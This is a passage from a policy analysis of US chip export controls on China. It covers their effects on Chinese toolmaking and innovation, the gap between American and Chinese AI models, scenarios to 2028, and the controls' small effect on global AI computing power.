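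A company can shrink and still spend more of its money on research, so these losses do not contradict Liu and colleagues. Albertson and colleagues review several studies that find more research or patenting after listing, though other researchers have found fewer and weaker patents. Foreign companies may also bring less knowledge to China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields relative to other fields.

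Jin and colleagues counted how often software developers copied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. For projects related to large language models, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers they linked to China and by 0.012 among those they linked to the United States. They take this as a sign that restrictions push Chinese developers towards open models. But they inferred each developer's country from the time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so the "Chinese" group probably includes many people in India and Europe.

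#### What China would have done anyway

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policies already restricted foreign companies' access to the market as domestic companies improved. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites the solar industry, which China came to dominate even though the United States never restricted exports of the tools that make solar cells. By this argument, selling China more chipmaking tools would have helped its factories without making its government any less determined to replace foreign tools.

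The controls have probably sped up Chinese toolmaking where domestic companies were already close to catching up, such as in etching. They have also slowed Chinese chipmaking wherever it still depends on a machine or part that China cannot make. A factory may fall behind for several years while its suppliers learn, then advance faster once they have caught up.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

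The three arguments lead to different predictions:

| If the controls mainly... | Chinese chips | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Bind already | Memory limits output through 2027, and developers still prefer smuggled or rented Nvidia chips | The gap stays at roughly three to ten months, with slower service and fewer experiments |
| Bind more later | Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's as stockpiles run out | The gap grows clearly, perhaps to a year or more |
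| Speed up Chinese production | CXMT meets its memory targets, and domestic tools spread to more advanced production lines | The gap stays at a few months, and developers train leading models mainly on Chinese chips |

The gap between American and Chinese models will not be enough to determine how much the controls have slowed China. It could stay small because Chinese chips have improved or because Chinese developers are still distilling American models. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on chips with Chinese memory would be much stronger evidence of self-sufficiency. New exceptions to the controls would also make the gap harder to interpret. If China imports large numbers of H200s, for example, a small gap in 2028 will be weak evidence of what the controls could have done without those imports.

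### Whether the controls slow AI as a whole

So far the controls do not seem to have slowed AI much worldwide. The suppliers have kept investing, and the computing power of new chips still doubles about every nine months. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China usually have other buyers, because the memory and factory capacity needed to make them are scarce. The controls therefore mostly change who gets the chips.

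Even if nobody else had bought the chips that the controls kept from China, the effect on the world's total AI computing power would be small. Suppose China would have had a quarter of that total without the controls, compared with a tenth today, and the rest of the world had what it has now. The total would then be 20% larger. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the industry makes up that difference in ln(1.2) ÷ ln(2.5) years, or about two and a half months.

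Lost sales could also slow the suppliers by reducing what they spend on research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers affected by controls stopped selling to their Chinese customers, and that their market value, profitability and employment fell. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign of harm to innovation across thirty chip companies. Nvidia in particular has had more orders than it could fill.

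A complete break with China might do more damage than the present controls, which still allow sales of most ordinary chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the harm to American chipmakers' sales and research budgets if they lost the whole Chinese market.

The controls may also speed up AI in some respects. China is building memory plants and chip factories that it might otherwise have built later or not at all, which adds to the world's capacity. The addition is small for now, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but it could matter by the 2030s. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods for saving computing power, and American companies can use those methods on many more chips.
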